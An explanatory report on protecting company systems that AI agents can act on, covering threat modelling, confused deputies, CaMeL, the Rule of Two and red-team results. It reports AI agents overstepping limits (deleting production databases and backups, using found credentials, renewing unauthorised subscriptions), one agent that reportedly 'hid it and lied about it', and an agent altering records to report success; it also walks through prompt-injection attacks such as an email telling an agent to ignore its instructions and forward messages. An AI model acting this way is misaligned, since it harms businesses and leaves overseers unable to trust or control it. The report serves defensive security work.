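# Protecting the business systems that AI agents can act upon

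## What an AI agent in a company can reach, and where opinions divide

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to pursue a goal. Companies connect agents to ledgers, customer databases, mailboxes and cloud accounts, so a mistake by the agent, or an attacker's influence over it, can damage those systems. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted the firm's production database and the attached backups. The model itself was unaffected, but Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, put the resulting outage at more than 30 hours. The hosting provider later recovered the database and backups.

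### The parts of an agent

An AI agent works in a loop. It plans a step, acts, reads the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of an employee asking an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photograph, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again. Anthropic lists four components: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which the agent runs. Anyone protecting the business also needs to consider credentials and memory separately, because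 both can outlast the task.

The model chooses the next step, but it produces only text, so by itself it can read a receipt but cannot file one. Some of that text takes the form of a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular values. The harness is the software that carries out those requests. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the session history and any retrieved material. The model returns an answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness checks the call against its permission rules, executes it, appends the result to the history and calls the model again. A harness can include an instruction to flag any expense over a hundred dollars, which the model may fail to follow. It can also refuse, in code, to submit a claim until the user has confirmed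 it.

Changing the harness, the software a model runs in, changes the results even when the model stays the same. Liu cites the WildClawBench benchmark, on which GPT-5.4 scored 48.4% in one harness and 56.8% in another. These scores measure capability, not safety, and Liu does not treat such comparisons as clean causal estimates. Still, they make it hard to describe how a model behaves at work without naming its harness.

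Tools are the functions or connections through which an agent reads from or acts on other systems. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for linking models to outside data and software. The most important systems that tools connect to are the systems of record, which include the ledger, the customer database and anything else the business treats as authoritative. A single connection can give an agent very different powers. For example, a ticketing service may let an agent search tickets, change them, send them outside the company and administer the service itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) treats these powers separately, because approving a familiar service is not the same as approving everything it can do.

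Credentials are the keys, tokens and passwords that those systems accept as proof of permission. Security engineers apply the rule of least privilege to them, giving each identity only the access its work requires. Companies often break this rule when they set up agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

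Much of the excess access comes from giving an agent all of somebody's permissions, and the risk depends on whose they are. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026), of Google's parent company, describe "ambient authority", where an agent receives all of its user's permissions, which are often broader than the user needed. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners worry about agents that run with their creator's access, because an attacker who takes over such an agent gains that access too. Other agents run on the company's own credentials. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that a developer who has no access to a code repository can ask such an agent to fetch the repository's contents.

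Memory is whatever the harness saves between sessions, such as notes, summaries and files of standing instructions. It lets an agent resume long tasks, but an attacker who influences one session can use it to plant instructions that the model will read in later ones. Liu observes that the planted text then passes for legitimate institutional knowledge.

### What protecting the model leaves open

A developer can usefully guard a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, against theft and tampering, and filter the model's outputs for dangerous or confidential text. Neither measure protects the customer database. Securing the weights does not narrow an agent's permissions, and the filter will not flag a well-formed instruction to delete a storage volume, which an engineer's script might send for good reasons. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hosting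 provider's own account of the deletion of PocketOS's data, Abdelwahab writes that the request carried a valid token and that the provider's interface processed it as it would have processed one from an automated deployment.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a fuller list of what a company must protect once agents delegate work to one another. The list includes company data, tools and the operations they expose, cloud resources, outward channels such as email and web posting, irreversible actions such as transfers and deletions, and the audit trail, but not model weights.

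Older controls such as firewalls, access checks at the entrance to an application and data-loss prevention have a related gap, because they look for data or requests crossing a boundary. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that leakage remains a danger, but that the risk distinctive to agents is inside the company, where a sequence of decisions and actions can alter a business process in ways the company never authorised.

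Better model training reduces the risk but does not remove it. Part of the risk comes from prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells an agent searching the inbox to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. An attacker can try this without a password, just by sending an email. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, monitors live traffic and has outside testers attack its systems, but it still tells customers that these safeguards combined do not guarantee protection.

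Ordinary error accounts for the rest. Liu calculates that an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), assuming the errors are independent. Many such mistakes do no harm, and whether one does depends largely on what the agent had access to when it made it.

### One invoice, handled three ways

OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent process an invoice. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor record, and escalates if something looks unusual. Conventional software applies rules its developers wrote in advance, the same way every time, and stops when the input falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and the related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and adapts when information is incomplete.

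An employee, conventional software and an AI agent would all make the same payment on an approved invoice. They respond differently when a document-signing subscription that the invoice process depends on is about to lapse. The employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and refers it to someone with the authority to make it. The software stops because it has no rule for renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task and try to pay. If the vendor is permitted and the sum is within the limit, every check lets the payment through, even though signing a contract has legal consequences and nobody gave the agent authority to sign one. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

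The comparison is rather simplified, and it comes from a company that sells agents. Employees also approve renewals they should have questioned, and software with fixed rules will pay a fraudulent invoice that satisfies them. But the example does show a gap in the checks, which covered the vendor and the amount but not whether a renewal was part of the agent's job. Nobody attacked the agent, and no component malfunctioned.

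### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI uses three terms to compare deployments of AI agents. An agent's reachable surface is all the data, systems, actions and destinations it can get to, including through credentials it can find. Its blast radius is the harm it can still do after the company has enforced the controls around it. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can bring about before it needs another independent decision from a person or a separate system.

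An agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies has a broad reachable surface because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to people outside the company. Requiring staff to approve every message limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read the records, and the same information could leave by another permitted route. A company cannot always reverse such a disclosure, even though reading the records does not change the database. The blast radius is therefore larger than the approval step suggests.

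The maximum completed effect needs its own calculation because it can far exceed the limit on a single action. For example, an invoice agent might have a limit of $5,000 per payment, no limit on the number of payments, and a reviewer who checks the list each evening. If the agent can make 200 payments in a day, it could send out $1 million before the reviewer checks the list, without any payment exceeding the limit. A company that recorded only the limit per payment would understate its exposure by a factor of 200. The same calculation applies to any consequential action, meaning one whose effect is costly, regulated or hard to reverse.

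### What the company can restore

How much harm remains also depends on recovery state, meaning the backups, snapshots, logs and configurations that a company can use to return a system to a known-good condition. The agent may be able to reach these too, and a copy that it can delete along with the original protects against very little. Logs also need protection. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a patching agent with broad write access that deletes the firewall logs when a malicious insider adds that instruction to a routine request.

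Businesses set two targets for recovering from a failure. The recovery point objective is how much recent work the business may lose, measured as a span of time before the failure, and it determines how often the company must copy its data. The recovery time objective is how long restoration may take, and it determines how fast staff must be able to find a good copy, load it and check it. A car-rental firm with customers waiting at the counter might tolerate losing an hour's bookings and going two hours without the system, while an archive of old contracts could probably wait a week.

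*Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, describes two ways to recover a common type of database. Scheduled snapshots restore the data as it stood at the last snapshot, so a company that takes one every night can lose up to a day's work. Point-in-time recovery uses a continuous archive of changes to rebuild the database as it stood at any moment in the period the archive covers, including just before a destructive command.

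Slow detection makes the loss bigger because the company needs a clean recovery point, a stored copy made before the damage began and unaffected by it. If an agent corrupts records for three days before anyone notices, and snapshots run nightly, the newest clean copy may be as much as four days old. The objectives are also only targets. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane wrote that the most recent backup he could restore from at the time was three months old. Railway's guide opens with the sentence "A backup you have never restored is unverified," which applies well beyond its own product.

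### Four views on where protection belongs

Some would build agents that recognise planted instructions and stop to ask before doing damage. Others would make every system the agent can reach enforce its own limits, whatever the agent requests. Those who put recovery first want backups, logs and restoration procedures that still work if the agent and the limits around it fail. The most cautious would keep agents to low-risk work and leave consequential actions to people.

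Few people hold only one of these views. Anthropic trains its models to resist injection and also urges customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they grant. OpenAI says no single layer of control can establish that an action is safe. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) treats tested backups and restoration exercises as part of security in the AI era, and its roadmap calls for approval of any action that changes a system's state. Crane asked for tokens with narrower permissions, confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself and backups stored separately from the original data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners draw on all four views. They recommend hardening the agent, restricting its privileges, preparing to reverse its actions and, in the meantime, confining it to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

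The dispute is therefore about which protection must still hold when the others have failed. In that situation, the model has followed a planted instruction, the token grants more access than anyone knew, and the person asked to approve the action has approved it.

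## How to model the threats to systems an agent can act upon

A company can find out which protections must hold through threat modelling, the practice of examining a system as an adversary would, to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, takes four questions from the field's manifesto. In OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), they cover what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond to those dangers, and whether the response was adequate. For agents, OpenAI recommends tracing the path from untrusted material to a consequential action and then finding the independent boundary that limits the effect. Combining the two gives a procedure of six steps:

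1. State the task that the company has authorised.
2. List the inputs that can influence the agent.
3. List the agent's identities and credentials, including those it could find.
4. Trace each path from an untrusted input to a consequential action.
5. Name the independent control that limits each path.
6. Record what would trigger a new review.

An accounts-payable agent at a fictional company reads supplier email, edits vendor records and prepares payments. A clerk then releases the payments at the bank.

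### The task and the inputs

The task statement has to be narrow enough to rule things out. "Process supplier invoices" would cover almost anything, including the subscription renewal that nobody had authorised. A better version is "match each invoice from an existing supplier to a purchase order, update that supplier's contact details when they change, and prepare the payment for the clerk". Changing a supplier's bank account is not part of this task, but the agent can still do it because it has permission to edit vendor records.

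The agent's inputs include instructions from staff, emails and their attachments, files in a shared invoice folder, vendor records, tool responses and the agent's own memory. Tool descriptions are also inputs, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

For each input, the company should list who can put text into it. Anyone can write to the supplier mailbox. Only staff and the agent can write to the vendor records, but the agent fills in some fields from supplier emails. An outsider's words can therefore end up in a trusted database, where the agent will later read them without any sign of where they came from.

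### Drawing the agent's reach

To map an agent's reach, the company starts from the agent's own identity (an account that a system recognises), follows each credential to the systems it opens, searches those systems for more credentials, and repeats until it finds nothing new.

The accounts-payable agent has three credentials. Its harness also gives it a memory and an internet-connected script runner for converting spreadsheets. A contractor has left an old migration script containing a cloud administrator's token in the invoice folder.

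```
Agent's own identity
├─ mailbox token ───► supplier mailbox: read, send
├─ accounting key ──► accounting system: read, edit vendor
│                     records, prepare payments
├─ harness ─────────► memory: read, write
│                     script runner: run code
└─ folder token ────► invoice folder: read, write
   └─ FOUND: cloud administrator's token
      ├─► accounting database: read, change, delete
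      ├─► payroll database: read, change, delete
      ├─► backup store: read, change, delete
      ├─► audit-log store: read, change, delete
      └─► secrets store: read, change, delete
          └─ FOUND: company's bank credential
             └─► bank: release payments
```

The counts below are illustrative and do not come from a real company.

| | As configured | After the agent finds the token |
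|---|---|---|
| Identities it can act under | 1 | 3 |
| Credentials | 3 | 5 |
| Systems | 5 | 11 |
| Possible actions | 10 | 26 |
| Consequential actions | 3 | 14 |

As configured, the three consequential actions are sending email, editing vendor records and running code that can send data over the internet. Preparing a payment does not count, because the clerk must still release it. With the token, the agent can also change or delete the contents of five systems. One of them, the secrets store, holds the bank credential, so the agent can now release payments without the clerk.

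The count weights every action equally, which understates the change. Sending email appears once in each column, but after the discovery the agent could email payroll data. The count also includes only credentials somebody has found, so the agent's true reach may be larger.

Credentials can leak when one agent hands work to another. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful token for managing code repositories. During a handoff, the token leaks to a second agent with fewer privileges. An attacker who sends that agent a crafted request can then make a private repository public or delete it.

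### Tracing paths and testing the controls

The most obvious attack path is ordinary payment fraud. An attacker poses as a supplier and sends a message claiming that the supplier has changed banks. The message may contain a prompt injection or just the false claim. The agent updates the bank details and prepares the next payment. A clerk sees a familiar name and an expected amount, and releases the money. The clerk's approval does not protect against this fraud unless the approval screen shows that the account number recently changed.

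The company could instead make the accounting system reject any change the agent makes to bank details and send it to the clerk, who telephones the supplier to check. This would make the accounting system an enforcement point, a place outside the model where software allows or blocks an action by fixed rules. But the clerk takes the telephone number from the vendor record, and the agent's job includes updating contact details. An attacker could send a new telephone number on Monday and new bank details on Thursday, and the clerk would call the attacker to check the change.

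A control is independent only if the agent can neither change it nor supply the facts it relies on. In this case, the company can easily make the control independent by keeping the phone number for these calls in a field that the agent cannot edit.

A path through the migration token needs a different control. Only the script runner can present that token to the cloud provider, so cutting the runner's internet connection removes 16 of the agent's 26 actions and one of its routes for leaking data. The agent could still email the token to an attacker, so the company must also revoke it.

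OpenAI works through a similar case in which a coding agent is assigned to fix a bug. The repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. OpenAI considers instructions to the agent a weak defence here. It relies on repository rules that block unsafe changes, and on permissions that let the agent propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the effects don't reach production.

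### The confused deputy

In the bank-details fraud, the sender of the email doesn't have permission to edit vendor records, but the agent does, and it edits them for the sender. Security engineers call the agent a confused deputy, which is a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its authority.

The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates source code into a working program, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. According to EPFL's retelling, the compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user did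 not have permission to open that file, but the compiler did.

The access check worked as designed but still gave the wrong answer. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, attributes the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the system and the user. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file, not whose authority it was using.

Hardy concluded that computers needed capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing records.

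The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a modern version. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action.

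OWASP recommends limiting the agent's permissions and checking that whoever submits a request has the authority to make it. The authority check would stop a junior employee from using an agent's broader access, but it would not stop the bank-details fraud if the agent is working for a clerk who is allowed to change bank details. The check would pass because the clerk has the authority, even though the request came from a stranger's email. Hardy's compiler at least received the file name in a place meant for the user's choice, whereas an agent reads instructions and data in the same stream of text.

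### Backups, logs and memory as targets

The graph should include backups, audit logs and the agent's memory, which an inventory of business systems can easily leave out because nobody does daily work in them.

Backups need protection against reading as well as deletion. The accounts-payable company's backup store contains a copy of the payroll, so restricting access to the payroll database would not protect the salaries if the agent could still read the backups. None of OWASP's ten categories of agent risk or the eight failure classes that OpenAI suggests testing is specifically about backups, so a company that works from those lists has to add backups itself.

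Investigators use audit logs to work out what happened and which records to restore. The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Investigators also need the logs to show which task and which input led to a change, not only that the agent's identity made it.

Sotiropoulos gives an example of a threat to an assistant's memory that closely fits accounts payable. A false entry in the memory leads the assistant to report that a supplier payment has met the policy requirements, and a finance employee relies on that report to approve a fraudulent payment. Deleting the original email would not remove the false entry.

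### Attackers, mistakes and compromised components

Tracing paths from untrusted inputs works well for modelling an outside attacker, who has to get text in front of the agent. Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker emails hidden instructions to an employee, who later asks the assistant to summarise the thread. The assistant instead gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them outside the company, using the employee's permissions. For an attack like this, the company needs to know who can write to each input, how often the model follows planted instructions, and what the agent can do when that happens.

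An agent can cause harm without an attacker, either by mistake or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its operators intended. Sotiropoulos cites a coding agent from Replit, a software company, that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. Replit's chief executive said that the agent then "hid it and lied about it". The agencies give the example of an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. An accounts-payable agent told to clear a backlog of unmatched invoices could edit vendor records until the invoices matched. To find such cases, the company should consider each consequential action the agent can take and ask what would happen if the agent took it for a bad reason. The company should also have evidence of what happened that does not come from the agent.

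A compromised component is already inside the system. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling tool to a customer-support agent without reviewing the tool's privileges. An attacker takes over the tool. The agent still relies on permission decisions it stored at start-up, so the attacker can call sensitive account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Filtering customers' messages would not stop this attack. Better model training might not either, because a component with its own credentials can act without manipulating the model. The organisation should therefore ask what each component could do with its credentials if an attacker controlled it.

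The three sources can combine, as when an attacker exploits an agent's honest mistake. Separating them still matters when a company chooses controls, because it learns little about the other two if it tests only with malicious emails.

### When to review the model again

A threat model describes one configuration, and agents change often. OpenAI recommends recording clear triggers for a new review. For the accounts-payable agent, these would include a new tool, a change to an existing tool's permissions, a higher payment limit and the discovery of a stray credential. A new model or harness should also trigger a review.

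Some triggers come from outside the agent's own configuration. In the procurement scenario, the danger grew as other agents began to rely on the procurement agent's output. If a forecasting agent starts to read the vendor records, a false entry in them can do more damage, even though nobody has changed the accounts-payable agent. Each trigger therefore needs a named owner who is responsible for noticing it.

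### What the main frameworks add

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, sorts threats into six types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Applying it to each connection in the graph raises useful questions, such as whether somebody could imitate a supplier or whether the company could prove who requested a change to a bank account. But OWASP notes that STRIDE grew out of traditional software vulnerabilities and needs extending for AI. In the unauthorised subscription renewal, for example, the agent used its own identity to pay a permitted vendor a permitted amount, which fits none of the six types well. OWASP suggests MAESTRO, an extension that examines an agent system layer by layer, but does not insist on it, partly because elaborate methods can put newcomers off.

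MITRE ATLAS, from an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It helps a company build realistic attacks for testing, but is less useful for modelling mistakes that an agent makes without being attacked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend ATLAS for threat modelling, but caution that it concentrates on the weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. They make the same criticism of OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, which is separate from its list for agents.

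The agencies' own guidance, from May 2026, has five categories of risk:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, or somebody steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the organisation sets the system up badly, for instance by checking permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in unintended ways, or an attacker manipulates it.
- **Structure:** faults spread through the connections between agents, tools and data.
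- **Accountability:** nobody can establish which component or decision caused an outcome.

These categories cover accidents as well as attacks, and considering accountability helps a company identify the evidence it will need afterwards. But the categories are broad, and one event can fall under several. The procurement scenario, for example, illustrates privilege risk but also involves misplaced trust between agents and misleading logs.

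OpenAI and the agencies differ on where to begin. OpenAI finds it easier to model discrete components, such as tokens and tools, before modelling the wider system. The agencies call traditional component-level analysis insufficient and recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions across the whole system. The telephone-number fraud supports their concern, because updating a contact number and calling the number on file are each reasonable, so separate reviews could approve both. A small company can still begin with components if it then traces complete paths.

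### Using OWASP's list for agents

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduces the entries and names a case for six of them.

| Entry | Named case | How it could affect the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak | An email tells it to forward other suppliers' invoices |
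| 2. Tool misuse | Amazon Q | It overwrites valid vendor records while removing duplicates |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | None | It uses the migration token |
| 4. Supply-chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit | An altered tool feeds it harmful instructions |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT | It runs a script attached to an invoice |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack | A false note marks a bank account as verified |
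| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | None | Not relevant while it works alone |
| 8. Cascading failures | None | One false vendor record affects many payments |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | None | A confident summary persuades the clerk to release a payment |
| 10. Rogue agents | Replit | It alters records to clear a backlog and reports success |

The published accounts of how OWASP compiled the list do not explain the order of its entries, although the numbering looks like a ranking. OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers gave input, and that an expert review board then carried out an evaluation. Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, says the team also combined real incidents and exploits with expert views and held a large public consultation. None of these accounts describes a scoring method or how much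 weight the incidents carried. Some of the contributors also sell security products for agents, though the breadth of the consultation limits any one firm's influence.

OWASP's separate list for language-model applications shows how much expert opinion and incident records can differ. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, according to ReversingLabs, the project also collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

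That explanation is plausible, but the same gap would appear if experts overrated the threat. Public records cannot show which explanation is right, because companies do not report every attack and a database of software flaws will miss many quiet frauds. Ranking threats by incident counts alone is therefore no better than ranking them by expert votes alone.

OWASP's list for agents is most useful for finding threats a company missed when it traced its own paths. The company should use those paths to rank the threats. Human-agent trust exploitation is ninth on the list, but it probably belongs near the top for the accounts-payable agent, which is configured so that the clerk's approval is the last check before the money leaves.

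## The view that protection belongs in the agent itself

When the accounts-payable agent changes a supplier's bank details, the accounting system receives a valid request from an account with permission to make it. The request doesn't show why the agent made it, but the agent's context does, because it includes the clerk's instruction, the supplier's email and every step in between. A rule in the accounting system has to treat all such changes alike or sort them by a test written in advance. A well-built agent could make a change the clerk asked for and refuse one requested in a stranger's email.

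The same reasoning applies to the lapsing subscription. An agent that compared the renewal with its task would have stopped, even if nobody had written a rule about renewals.

Protecting the agent is also much quicker than rebuilding every system it uses. A large company may run thousands of applications, some decades old and some belonging to suppliers, and most have no way to check the purpose of a request. When the company adopts a better model, the agent handles all of them better from that day. Companies already rely on their staff's judgment in this way, since no rulebook lists every payment a bookkeeper should question.

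Some people who hold this view rely on the model's judgement. They train it to resist planted instructions, then add classifiers or a second model to catch what it misses. Others assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, so they build the agent to prevent outside text from determining its actions.

### Training a model to resist

Developers teach models an order of authority, usually called the instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions come above the user's, which come above anything in an email, a web page or a tool's response. A model that has learned the hierarchy should take facts from a supplier's email and ignore any orders in it.

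It is hard to train a model to resist attacks it has not seen before. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that collections of known attacks are small, so a model can learn to resist them and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, at the same time as the models it attacked. In each round, the training software chose a task, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a harmful goal such as leaking simulated private data. GPT-Red wrote an injection, tried it on the defending model and revised it. Automatic checks discarded attacks that no realistic outsider could carry out. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack worked. The defending model earned one for both resisting the attack and completing its original task, because a model rewarded only for resisting could score perfectly by refusing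 to do anything.

GPT-Red found working attacks against every model in the GPT-5 series before GPT-5.6. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 the company's most robust model to date, but they write that robustness "remains far from solved".

### Classifiers and reviewing models

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here harmless or suspicious. A company can run one on everything the agent reads and hold back whatever the classifier flags. A reviewing model has the broader job of judging whether an action the agent proposes fits the user's request. Google combines a hardened model with detection models and further safeguards, and says this pushes attackers towards methods that require more resources or are easier to spot.

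These additions vary widely in how much they help. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. Because the older safeguards barely helped, a company learns little from knowing that an agent has extra safeguards unless someone has measured what they stop.

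A reviewing model may also fall for the same evasions as the model it supervises, as Mallah (2026) warns in *NIST RFI Response*, a filing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. A company can lower that risk by showing the reviewer only the clerk's request and the proposed action, so that the attacker's text never reaches it. But a reviewer that has not read the email cannot tell whether the new bank account came from the supplier or from someone else.

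### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL splits the agent's work between two models and puts ordinary software between them.

Suppose the clerk writes, "Update Harrow Paper's details from its latest email, and send a confirmation to the address we have on file." An agent built like CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

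1. **Plan.** A "privileged" model receives the clerk's request and nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the new details, updates the vendor record and sends the confirmation. Because this model never reads the email, nothing in the email can add a step.
2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is conventional software, executes the program one line at a time.
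3. **Extract.** When the program needs a fact from the email, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return data in the form the program asked for, such as a telephone number. A planted instruction might make it return the wrong number, but cannot make it send anything.
4. **Label.** The interpreter attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may receive it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
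5. **Check.** Before every tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with policies written in code. One policy might accept a telephone number from a supplier's email but stop a bank account number from the same source until the clerk confirms it. Another might stop payroll data from going to anyone outside the company.

Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels capabilities, the term Hardy used for his solution to the confused deputy problem. In the bank-details fraud, the account number would still be labelled as coming from the email when it reached the policy check, so the policy could block it.

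CaMeL's security comes from its interpreter, which applies its policies the same way however badly either model performs. CaMeL therefore builds an enforcement point into the agent, and the company does not have to change the accounting system.

CaMeL makes an agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks such as handling email and bank transfers, it completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, against 84% for an undefended agent. Some tasks do not suit a plan made in advance. If the clerk asks the agent to "do whatever Harrow Paper's email requests", the planning model cannot plan the steps without the email's contents, and the design forbids letting the email supply them. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if these require the clerk's confirmation too often, the clerk will probably start confirming without reading.

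CaMeL also does not guarantee that the data is true. The agent's job includes updating contact details, so the policy has to accept a telephone number from an email, and the attacker in the telephone-number fraud could still plant a false one. The label would help later only if the accounting system stored it with the number.

Some models are also most vulnerable to false data. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models that were writing compliance documents from material containing injections. Against GPT-4o, now an old model, 30% of the attacks meant to override its instructions succeeded, compared with 100% of those meant to falsify the document's content. The average success rate across all types of attack ranged from 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

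### Rules on what an agent may combine

A company that cannot rebuild its agents around an interpreter can still control which powers it combines in a single agent. In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of them blocks this attack, and the company does not need to know how well its model resists malicious instructions.

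Meta published a broader version, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised, and Meta suggests human approval or some other reliable form of validation.

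The difference between the two rules matters for the accounts payable agent, which as configured has every power on both lists. If the company stopped it from sending email and cut the script runner's internet connection, the agent would no longer have the full trifecta or any obvious way to leak data. But it could still read a stranger's email and edit vendor records, so the bank-details fraud would work as before. Meta's rule covers this case because editing a record changes state.

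To comply with Meta's rule, the company could split the job between two agents. One would read the mailbox and fill in a form with proposed changes, without access to the accounting system. The other would make the changes, but would read only forms the clerk had approved. This resembles a rough, hand-built version of CaMeL, and it carries the same risk that the form contains false information.

Neither rule makes an agent safe in general. Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without private data, for example by vandalising a public website. Their protection also depends heavily on which systems the company counts as sensitive. The rules do little to prevent destructive mistakes that an agent makes without any attacker. Many of the agents that companies most want have to read messages, consult records and then act, so Meta's rule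 will often require a person's approval.

### The tests of 2025

Early tests of trained resistance went badly. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a public competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several laboratories. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Their attempts, about 1.8 million in total, caused more than 62,000 policy violations, including unauthorised access to data and illicit financial actions.

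Measured per user session, attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For prohibited actions, the rate for hidden attacks was 36.8%. Dividing total successes by total attempts gives only about 3.4%, so a reader who confuses the two measures could greatly misjudge how vulnerable the agents were.

The organisers then ran 4,700 of the stronger attacks against 19 models. With a single query, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and after ten queries most were close to 100%. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer. These results do not measure current models, but they showed that a low success rate per attempt gave an agent little protection against an attacker who kept trying.

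Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original tests had mainly used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones, and had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 participants. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12.

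Nasr and colleagues tested both models trained to resist prompt injection and classifiers that detect it. One trained model allowed 2% of attacks on the standard test but 96% once the attacker adapted. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four detection models more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Making the detectors stricter would have blocked more legitimate text. The group still considers detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and cautions against ranking the defences by these figures because the tests differed. Some of the defences were also meant to stop users from extracting harmful content, a separate problem from prompt injection.

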